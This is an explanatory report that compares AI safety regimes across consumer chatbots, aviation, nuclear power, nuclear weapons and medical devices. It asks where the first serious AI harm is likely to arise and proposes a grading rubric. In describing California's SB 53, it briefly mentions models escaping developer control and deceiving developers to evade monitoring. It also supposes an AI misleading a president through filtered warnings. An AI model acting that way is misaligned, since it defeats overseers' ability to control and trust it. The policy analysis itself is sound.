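# Safety regimes and the first serious AI harm: regulated industries compared with consumer chatbots and agents

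## The claim, and what counts as a first serious harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) falls under different safety rules depending on where people use it. A company putting an AI system into an aircraft, a nuclear plant or a medical device has to satisfy the existing rules for those products, which regulators mostly wrote long before AI was involved. The company must make a case for the product's safety, report failures afterwards and, in bad cases, take the product out of use. Chatbots and agents are newer and reach the public with far fewer checks. A chatbot is a conversational AI product open to anyone for almost any purpose, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, for example on files, accounts, money or websites. Many of the serious AI harms on record come from these products, including suicides that families have blamed on chatbots in court.

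That contrast suggests that serious AI harm appears first where defences are weakest, so forecasters can use the strength of a domain's safety regime to predict where it will appear first. A domain is a field of use with its own rules, such as civil aviation or consumer chatbots. A defence is any technical or legal check that can stop a failure from becoming a harm. A safety regime is the set of rules, tests, reporting duties and enforcement powers that govern a product's safety before and after it reaches users. Serious AI harm means a death, a grave injury or a very large loss to which an AI system's behaviour contributed.

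### Three versions of the claim

People who make this claim may be describing the past, explaining it or predicting the future, and evidence for one of these can give no support to another.

The descriptive claim is that the serious harms recorded so far cluster in domains with weak safety regimes. Checking it requires a list of harms, a grade for the strength of each domain's regime, and attention to who compiled the list and how.

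The causal version of the claim is that harms cluster in consumer chatbots and agents because their defences are weak. It implies that the same chatbot would have hurt fewer people if it had first gone through something like aircraft certification. But other explanations fit the same list. Chatbots have so many users that even a very safe one would be involved in some deaths. They are also new, and safety rules tend to follow accidents. Aviation has strict rules today partly because so many people died in aircraft earlier. A count that starts in 2020 therefore includes the worst years of the new technologies but misses those of the older industries.

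As a forecast, the claim is that the next serious harm, and especially the next one much larger than any so far, will come from a weakly defended domain. This forecast can be right even if the causal explanation is wrong. If weak safety regimes and serious harm keep occurring together for some other reason, grading the regimes will still help predict where harm will occur.

The claim could also be wrong even if its description of the safety regimes is right, and this seems the more serious worry. An event that kills fifty people at once usually needs a crowd, a lot of energy, or a poison or pathogen. Governments regulate aircraft and reactors strictly because accidents there can kill many people at once, whereas a chatbot mostly harms one user at a time. Small harms could therefore keep coming from weakly regulated products while the first very large one comes from a heavily regulated field.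 However, a chatbot or agent can cause harm in a dangerous field from outside it, by helping someone make a weapon or by breaking into a power grid's computers. The grid operator may have excellent defences against failures of its own equipment but poor ones against someone else's agent.

Each threshold of harm has only one first event, and one event cannot establish a pattern. The claim is easier to test as a ranking of domains, by asking whether those with weaker safety regimes produce serious harms more often.

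### What a safety regime does, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, has terms for most of the stages, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Before sale, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) shows through a "conformity assessment" that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems are those in listed uses such as hiring, and those that serve as safety parts in products already under EU safety law. An outside body tests and certifies some of them. While the product is in use, the provider must carry out "post-market monitoring", which means collecting information on how it performs and looking for problems that need correcting. After a failure, a "withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a "recall" takes back or disables systems that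 people already have.

A mature regime has all of this, plus compulsory reporting and independent investigation, and has practised it for a long time. It also records near misses, the failures that hurt nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries do this as a formal part of their monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

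California's law on the most advanced models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), shows that a safety regime can be weak at one stage and still impose duties at another. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, large developers must publish their own safety framework and, at or before each release, a summary of their own risk assessments. They do not need official approval to release a model, but they must report certain incidents to the state.

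Checks before sale reduce the number of harms, while reporting duties increase the number that become known. Reporting duties alone can therefore make a well-regulated domain look worse than a badly regulated one.

### Exposure, documented harm and hazard rate

A documented harm is one that appears in a public record, such as an incident database, a regulator's file or a court complaint, whether or not anyone has proved the cause. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a widely used public list that volunteers build from news coverage, is "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported for TIME that the number of incidents in the database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, one of the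 database's editors, attributed part of the rise to closer press attention and said that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

Official reports may not fill the gap soon. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries until January 2027.

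Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, whether in users, flights, miles, procedures or tasks. Dividing harms by exposure gives the incident rate. The hazard rate is the expected number of harms above a stated threshold per year in one domain, so

hazard rate = exposure per year × incident rate.

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose people hold 500 billion chatbot conversations a year and one in 50 billion contributes to a death, giving a hazard rate of ten deaths a year. Suppose also that surgeons use a robot in 200,000 operations a year and it contributes to a death in one of every 100,000, giving a hazard rate of two. The chatbot is half a million times safer per use but five times as likely to be involved in the next death. A conversation and an operation are also different units, which is another reason not to rely on the per-use figure. Predicting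 where the next harm will occur requires the hazard rate, but judging whether weak defences are to blame requires the incident rate, because heavy use alone can raise the hazard rate.

### How the law draws the line

Both rates depend on a threshold, and fixing it is the forecaster's first step. Lawmakers have already tried, with very different results.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" results in any of four outcomes: "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or "serious harm to property or the environment". A single death is enough, and the definition sets no numerical threshold for the other harms. The clause on rights omits the word "serious",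 so a hiring program that discriminates unlawfully could qualify.

The definition matters mainly for Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines: two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen otherwise. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet because the rules classifying systems as high-risk have not started to apply. Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, which includes this year's amendments, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

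Since August 2025, makers of the biggest general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. The rule, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "without undue delay". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now also receives reports from companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

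California set its line far higher. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The model must also do its damage in one of three ways:

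- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law excludes lawful federal government activity and information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

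Fifty-one serious injuries meet the test even if nobody dies, but exactly 50 deaths do not. SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident", which has a much lower threshold in some cases. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model or from theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when somebody is in imminent danger. New York's lawmakers considered their own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version of the state's RAISE Act adopted California's "critical safety incident" instead.

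The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has no enforcement powers but has tried to establish common terms. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguish harm that has happened from harm that might. An "AI incident" has led, directly or indirectly, to injury or harm to health, including mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event, such as a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A "serious AI incident" involves a death or a serious version of the other harms. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda give no figures for what counts as serious and leave each jurisdiction to decide.

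### Four choices that change the answer

The size of the harm is the obvious choice. Three others matter about as much, and none of them is neutral between domains.

Definitions of serious harm differ, first, on whether separate deaths can be added together. The OECD wording covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda state that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. SB 53 counts only what happens in a single incident. Fifty-one separate suicides would therefore miss its main threshold, while one crash that killed 51 people would meet it, provided a frontier model had contributed in one of the listed ways. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Five qualified in full, two merited a lesser alert and three did not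 qualify. Mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots passed only because one criterion grouped cases with a shared root cause. Ten hand-picked incidents cannot show how often real rules miss serious harm, and the team was testing its own criteria, but the results illustrate why a rule that assesses each event separately will undercount harm spread across many people.

Causation is harder to judge. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, requires a clear link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. That rules out its example of a child who runs up a large bill by dialling a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant, because the assistant had nothing to do with the call. Most real cases are less clear. CSET attributes the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 to an Uber self-driving car that struggled to classify jaywalkers as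 pedestrians, but the US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form for the OECD that allows for such cases, with separate boxes for direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, among others. A forecaster who requires AI to be the main cause will exclude most chatbot deaths, because a person's own decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. Gomez and colleagues found that, for any single conversation, nobody can say whether a psychological harm would have happened without the AI.

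The claim also depends on what counts as AI, and whose AI. The EU defines an AI system partly by whether it "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. On a plain reading, that excludes software that follows fixed rules, such as the flight-control program that pushed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into fatal dives. SB 53 is far narrower, since its computing threshold also excludes the Uber car. Its exemption for lawful federal activity could also exclude military cases such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where AI's role is in dispute. Gomez and colleagues' criteria similarly excluded military targeting as out of scope. These exclusions remove some of the best evidence against the claim, cases in which long-established defences failed, so a forecaster who adopts a legal definition unchanged may unintentionally settle part of the argument.

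The table sets out where the first harm falls under different combinations.

| Threshold | Older automation counts | The system must infer from data | Only general-purpose models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Factories: an industrial robot killed a Ford worker in Michigan in 1979 | Roads: driver-assistance deaths, then the Uber collision | Consumer chatbots, if the AI need only contribute |
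| Many separate deaths, added up | Factories or roads | Roads, most likely | Consumer chatbots, most likely; SB 53 allows no adding up |
| One event with 50 or more deaths | Aviation: automation figured in crashes well before the 737 MAX | Military targeting, with Minab one candidate, if the AI need only contribute | None established |
| A loss of $1 billion | Finance: computerised selling in the 1987 stock-market crash, if contributing is enough | Welfare administration: the Dutch benefits case, if households' losses reach that sum | Fraud, if separate scams add up; no single event established |

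In the Dutch case, which CSET describes, a risk-prediction system wrongly marked thousands of families as committing benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt. Consumer chatbots, the domain that made the claim attractive, come first only in the right-hand column and only at the lower thresholds.

AI laws could borrow intermediate thresholds from finance. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for digital failures in that sector, which use several moderate triggers, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. The rules also make firms combine incidents with the same root cause. No AI law has yet adopted anything similar, and a breach that causes real distress to 10,000 people falls well below California's threshold.

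Two thresholds test the claim better than one. The lower is a single death to which an AI system contributed. It yields enough cases to compare domains, and separate deaths can be added to a running total for each domain. The upper uses SB 53's figures, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion lost in one incident, but drops its computing threshold, its list of three routes to harm and its exclusion of government activity. Both counts exclude software with fixed rules, though its failures are still good evidence of how well a mature regime handles automation. The forecaster should write down these definitions before looking at the record. The first harm at the lower threshold has already happened, on the road. The first at the upper threshold may still lie ahead, unless investigators conclude that AI contributed to the Minab strike or a similar earlier one.

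## Grading a domain's defences, with aviation and nuclear controls as the strong end

Grades are only useful for prediction if the forecaster assigns them before counting harms. A forecaster who already knows that a product has killed people will tend to grade its rules lower, and the grades will then seem to predict deaths that in fact influenced them. After fixing the thresholds, the forecaster should therefore score each domain's safety regime from its rules and their enforcement alone.

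### The eight questions

Eight questions cover most of what a safety regime does, from approval to withdrawal. A domain scores 0, 1 or 2 on each, for a maximum of 16.

| Question | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of safety before use | The developer can release the product without showing anyone that it is safe | The developer assesses itself, or an outside body checks only part of the case | An outside body must approve evidence about the specific product |
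| 2. Numerical safety target | None | A figure exists, but it covers only some serious failures or developers need not meet it | Developers must show that the worst failures stay below a stated rate |
| 3. Limits on where and how it operates | Almost any use, anywhere | Written limits that users can easily ignore | Limits that inspectors, licences or the equipment itself enforce |
| 4. Trained operators | Anyone may use it | Users have general professional training, or the company decides what they need | Binding rules require training and repeated tests for the specific equipment or post |
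| 5. Control of later changes | The developer can change it at will | The developer must assess or report changes, or approves them itself | Major changes need new approval from an outside body |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | Reporting is voluntary | The duty covers only some developers or only the worst harms, or reports stay inside the organisation | The duty covers serious harms and listed near misses, and reports go to an outside authority |
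| 7. Independent investigation | Only the company, the courts or journalists investigate | The regulator, the operator's own superiors or an occasional panel investigates | A standing body separate from both company and regulator investigates |
| 8. Power to withdraw | Nobody has it, short of a court | The power is narrow, slow or untested, or belongs to the product's owner | A regulator can quickly take the product out of use, and has done so |

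Most disagreements will be about whether a defence scores 1 or 2. A company's assessment of its own product earns only 1, however thorough it is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They also find that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

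The seventh question is whether the investigator is separate from the regulator, which matters because a regulator may have approved the product that failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. It warns that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations.

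To make the scores easier to reproduce, the forecaster should score the rules in force in one named country on one date, and give no credit for draft rules. If the evidence falls between two scores, the forecaster should use the lower one. The scores should also reflect the rules an AI system would face in that domain. An airline's customer-service chatbot, for example, doesn't go through aircraft certification. The scores below are for the United States, though Europe shares much of the aviation system.

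### Civil aviation: proof and the one-in-a-billion target

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness standards for large aircraft, in a process that can have up to eight phases (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*).

The proof for the aircraft's systems starts with a list of things that could go wrong, called failure conditions. Engineers classify each one by its worst likely effect, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be and how strictly they must develop any software involved.

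| Class | Worst likely effect | Highest average rate, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much less margin for error, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | D |
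| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. Accident records of the time suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has around 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

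(1 in 1 million) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An airliner that only just met it on all 100 would suffer a catastrophic system failure about once every 10 million hours. A separate rule bars any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely. An August 2024 FAA rule, cited in the FAA's *N 8110.120*, standardised the criteria for these assessments across systems such as flight controls and engines.

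Flying has become far safer while this regime has been in place. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 25,000 departures in the US and Canada in 1959, and at one in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. They credit regulation, including the FAA's guidance on system safety from the 1980s. They are arguing for regulation, though, and engines, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, so the rules can account for only part of the gain.

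### Software levels, and why learned models fit them badly

Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Software also fails in situations that its programmers got wrong, rather than by wearing out like a pump. Regulators therefore control how developers write and check software, mainly through the industry standard DO-178C, which FAA (2024) lists as acceptable for aircraft software.

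The standard sets 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E. From level C upwards, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that all the code has a reason to be there. They must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Tests must run every statement at level C and produce every outcome of every decision at level B. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Level A requires one test where both conditions are true, one where only the wheel condition fails and one where only the throttle condition fails.

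Machine learning breaks the link between requirements and code. To make a neural network recognise runways, a developer supplies labelled images instead of writing a description of a runway, and training adjusts the network's thousands or millions of weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why the usual checks work poorly on such a network. No particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway in haze", so engineers have little to trace. Test coverage becomes almost meaningless, because the network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, and a single test image can therefore give 100% coverage.

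The network's behaviour also depends on its training data. If the training images include few wet runways at night, an inspector can read all the code without finding the gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Moving the trained model from the developer's large computers to the small ones on an aircraft can also change its behaviour slightly.

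Learned models may still be safe, and Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that such models respond consistently to similar inputs. But it is difficult to show that they are safe enough. If a network made no mistakes on a million independent test images, a statistician could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about three in a million. Even if each image stood for an hour of flight, that bound would be 3,000 times too high to establish a rate of one in a billion flight hours. The bound also holds only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

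### Where approval of machine learning stands in late 2026

The two main regulators have taken opposite approaches. EASA is writing general standards first. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed public comments in March, but it had not published its responses as of September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026, AVweb). The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends its guidance to advanced automation, where a person may have little or no chance to intervene.

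In the meantime, EASA handles applications individually, using "special conditions" based on its concept papers. Applicants must provide "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process. They document where the data came from, test the model on independent data and record how they produced each version. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept no machine learning in components at levels A or B. It would also require models to learn from labelled examples and to finish learning before they go into use.

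The FAA starts from individual projects and plans to generalise later. According to its *Technical Discipline* page, assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA will begin with the fixed kind in less critical jobs. It settles new questions with each applicant through a document called an issue paper.

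A joint technical standard could bring the two together. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE and EUROCAE, the bodies drafting the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D, because the drafters could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA also objected that the draft concentrated on the development process and gave too little attention to testing the finished model. Research on the harder levels continues. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a July report from the FAA's technical centre, examines a level A system but carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

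Regulators have approved few AI functions for aircraft. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, Anac, approved a system for an Embraer aircraft that warns pilots they may run off the end of the runway, and announced a special condition for neural networks and other machine learning as part of the approval (Anac, 2025). EASA has since approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliner, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026), though it is unclear whether EASA assessed it as machine learning. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had expected EASA to certify runway-overrun warnings before any other AI function, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

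In the United States, Collins Aerospace has built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules, but that agreement does not permit its installation. Collins chose a level D function, which only gives advice that the pilot can ignore. The Embraer system also leaves the flying to the crew. Aviation's strongest defence against the risks of machine learning is currently to keep it out of jobs where its failure could be catastrophic.

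### The rest of aviation's score

Proof before use and the numerical target each score 2. Limits on operation also score 2, because an aircraft's approved manual sets its permitted weights, speeds and conditions, and a machine-learning developer must define the conditions its model can handle. Airline pilots need a rating for the type they fly and must pass repeated checks. Major changes to a certified design need fresh approval. EASA requires an analysis even when a company moves an unchanged model to different hardware.

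US operators must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) about accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates but does not regulate, and Wei and Heim report that this independence makes companies more willing to take part. Pilots and others can also report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people who report to it have less to fear. That voluntary system earns no points under the sixth question, but it collects reports of near misses that a compulsory one could easily fail to capture.

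The FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Aviation therefore scores 16 out of 16. A high score was to be expected, because anyone writing such a list of questions has aviation in mind from the start.

### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant's safety depends on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five layers. Good design and construction prevent faults, and control systems catch those that still occur. Emergency systems, such as backup cooling, deal with the accidents designers planned for. If the core is damaged anyway, the containment building and emergency procedures limit the release. Plans for sheltering and evacuation protect people outside the plant.

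Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables all four, the overall chance of failure rises to about one in 900. A fifth layer that the same flood could disable would hardly help.

Engineers estimate these risks through probabilistic risk assessment. They begin with an event that could start an accident, follow each possible sequence of successes and failures, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in damage to the core. As a made-up example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten. That sequence damages the core with a frequency of

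1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 per year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a total core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as its benchmark. If every American reactor were at that level, the country could expect about one damaged core a century. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those years came from designs that American regulators never assessed, but the record is still a reason to treat calculated frequencies with caution.

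The benchmark scores 1 because the NRC uses it to guide decisions but has not made it a legal limit for existing plants. Aviation's figure also appears in guidance, but it defines a legal requirement that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". Investigation also scores 1, because the NRC normally investigates accidents at plants it has licensed itself and the United States has no nuclear equivalent of the NTSB.

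Nuclear power scores 2 on each of the remaining six questions, which brings its total to 14. The NRC licenses each plant and each reactor operator, sets operating limits and must approve significant changes in advance. Plants must report emergencies within an hour and many lesser events within four or eight hours. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

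AI has had little effect on these rules so far. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan focused mainly on preparing its staff to review AI proposals and created no separate approval route for them. In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles under which the scrutiny of an AI system should depend on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. One of the best-known AI tools at an American nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California, searches documents and plays no part in controlling the reactor. A developer who wanted to use AI in a safety system would have to satisfy the existing licensing rules, which were difficult to meet even for ordinary digital controls.

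Those rules may soon loosen. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The score of 14 describes the long-standing regime, so it will need rechecking as each revised rule takes effect.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons need protection against accidental explosion and against a launch nobody should have ordered. The protection against accidents resembles aviation's. Since 1968 American designers have worked to keep the chance of accidental detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million if it is caught in a fire or crash. To guard against the second danger, coded locks block unauthorised use, and no one may be alone with a weapon.

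There is no comparable published figure for the risk of a mistaken launch, and AI is more likely to matter here. The main defence against such a launch is a person's judgement. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was an important step for China, which had said little on the subject in public. But the joint statement is narrower than the American policy because it doesn't mention the information behind the decision. An AI system that filtered satellite warnings could mislead a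 president who had only minutes to act, and a human would still formally have made the decision. Neither commitment includes a way to verify compliance, and the joint one is not a treaty.

Nuclear weapons controls score 2 only for limits on use and staff training. They score 1 on the other six questions, mostly because the government that owns the weapons also approves them, investigates their accidents and decides when to withdraw them. Military units must report accidents and lesser incidents, but mostly to their own superiors, and much of the record is secret. The total of 10 is low for a technology that people often cite as the model of careful control.

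### The scores, and how far to trust them

| Question | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of safety before use | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Numerical safety target | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Limits on operation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Trained operators | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Control of later changes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7. Independent investigation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
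| 8. Power to withdraw | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total out of 16** | **16** | **14** | **10** |

Adding the scores wrongly treats every question as equally important. A domain with full marks on only the first four questions would score 8, as would a domain with full marks on only the last four. The first domain's defences would have a good chance of preventing a serious harm, while the second's would mostly help people learn from it afterwards. Since the forecast is about where serious harm comes first, the five questions about prevention (1 to 5) probably deserve more weight than the three about response (6 to 8).

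Doubling the weight of those five gives aviation 26 out of 26, nuclear power 23 and nuclear weapons 17. The order stays the same and the percentages hardly change. Weighting will matter more for domains with similar totals, so the forecaster should rank them with and without it and distrust any result that depends on the choice. The forecaster also needs to treat reporting separately when comparing scores with recorded harms, because a strong reporting duty means more harms are recorded.

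A more serious weakness is that the rubric gives credit for rules on paper. Japan had a full set of nuclear regulations before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and would have scored well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the country's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. In the United States, NRC staff drafted an order in 2001 to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection, but the agency let it run into the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only its thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. In aviation, the FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' employees, which the rubric's first question doesn't account for.

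One partial remedy is to require a recent example of enforcement for every grade of 2. Aviation has one for proof before use. *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA held up the aircraft's certification in 2026 over an anomaly in its flight management software, and resumed only after concluding that the anomaly posed no safety risk. At the time, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, was pressing for faster approvals, according to airliners.de's *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*.

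The test can penalise a regime that works. The Peach Bottom order is almost forty years old, and unless the forecaster can find a newer one, nuclear power would lose a point for withdrawal. A long gap might mean that the NRC has become reluctant to act, or that plants now fix their problems before it has to step in. Inspection reports can help show which is true. If they don't, the forecaster should carry both scores forward.

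## Medical devices: what approval requires and what recalls show

Medical devices allow a test that a comparison between industries can't provide of the claim that weak defences lead to more harm. One regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversees everything from pacemakers to sleep trackers, but it examines some products much more closely than others. If the claim is right, the products that get less scrutiny should fail more often.

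### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including nearly all AI devices. Class III covers products that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as artificial heart valves.

A class III device normally needs premarket approval. The company must provide scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, which usually means a clinical trial.

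Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). The new product must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence may be laboratory tests, software documentation and, for a program that reads scans, a test on stored images. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the route does not require companies to test a product on patients before clearance.

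FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list, or 96%, had 510(k) clearance. The predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared, may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product, so small differences can build up over several generations without anyone testing the latest version on patients. The predicate may also contain no AI, as Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters for an investigation republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). He doubts that the FDA's traditional approach can ensure that AI devices are safe.

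The third route, De Novo classification, is for low- and moderate-risk products with no predicate. The FDA weighs the product's own benefits and risks and writes "special controls", requirements that every later product of that type must meet. The new product can then serve as a predicate. On 30 November 2026 the FDA published classification orders for two types of software, one of which analyses images from a camera the patient swallows. The special controls for that type address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The classification had applied since December 2023, almost three years before the FDA published the order.

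### Approving updates in advance

A machine-learning model can go out of date as hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients changes. A company with a 510(k) clearance must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, but the company itself first judges whether a change meets that test.

Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can also ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will retrain and test the model, and assesses the risks. The company can then make those changes without applying again. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

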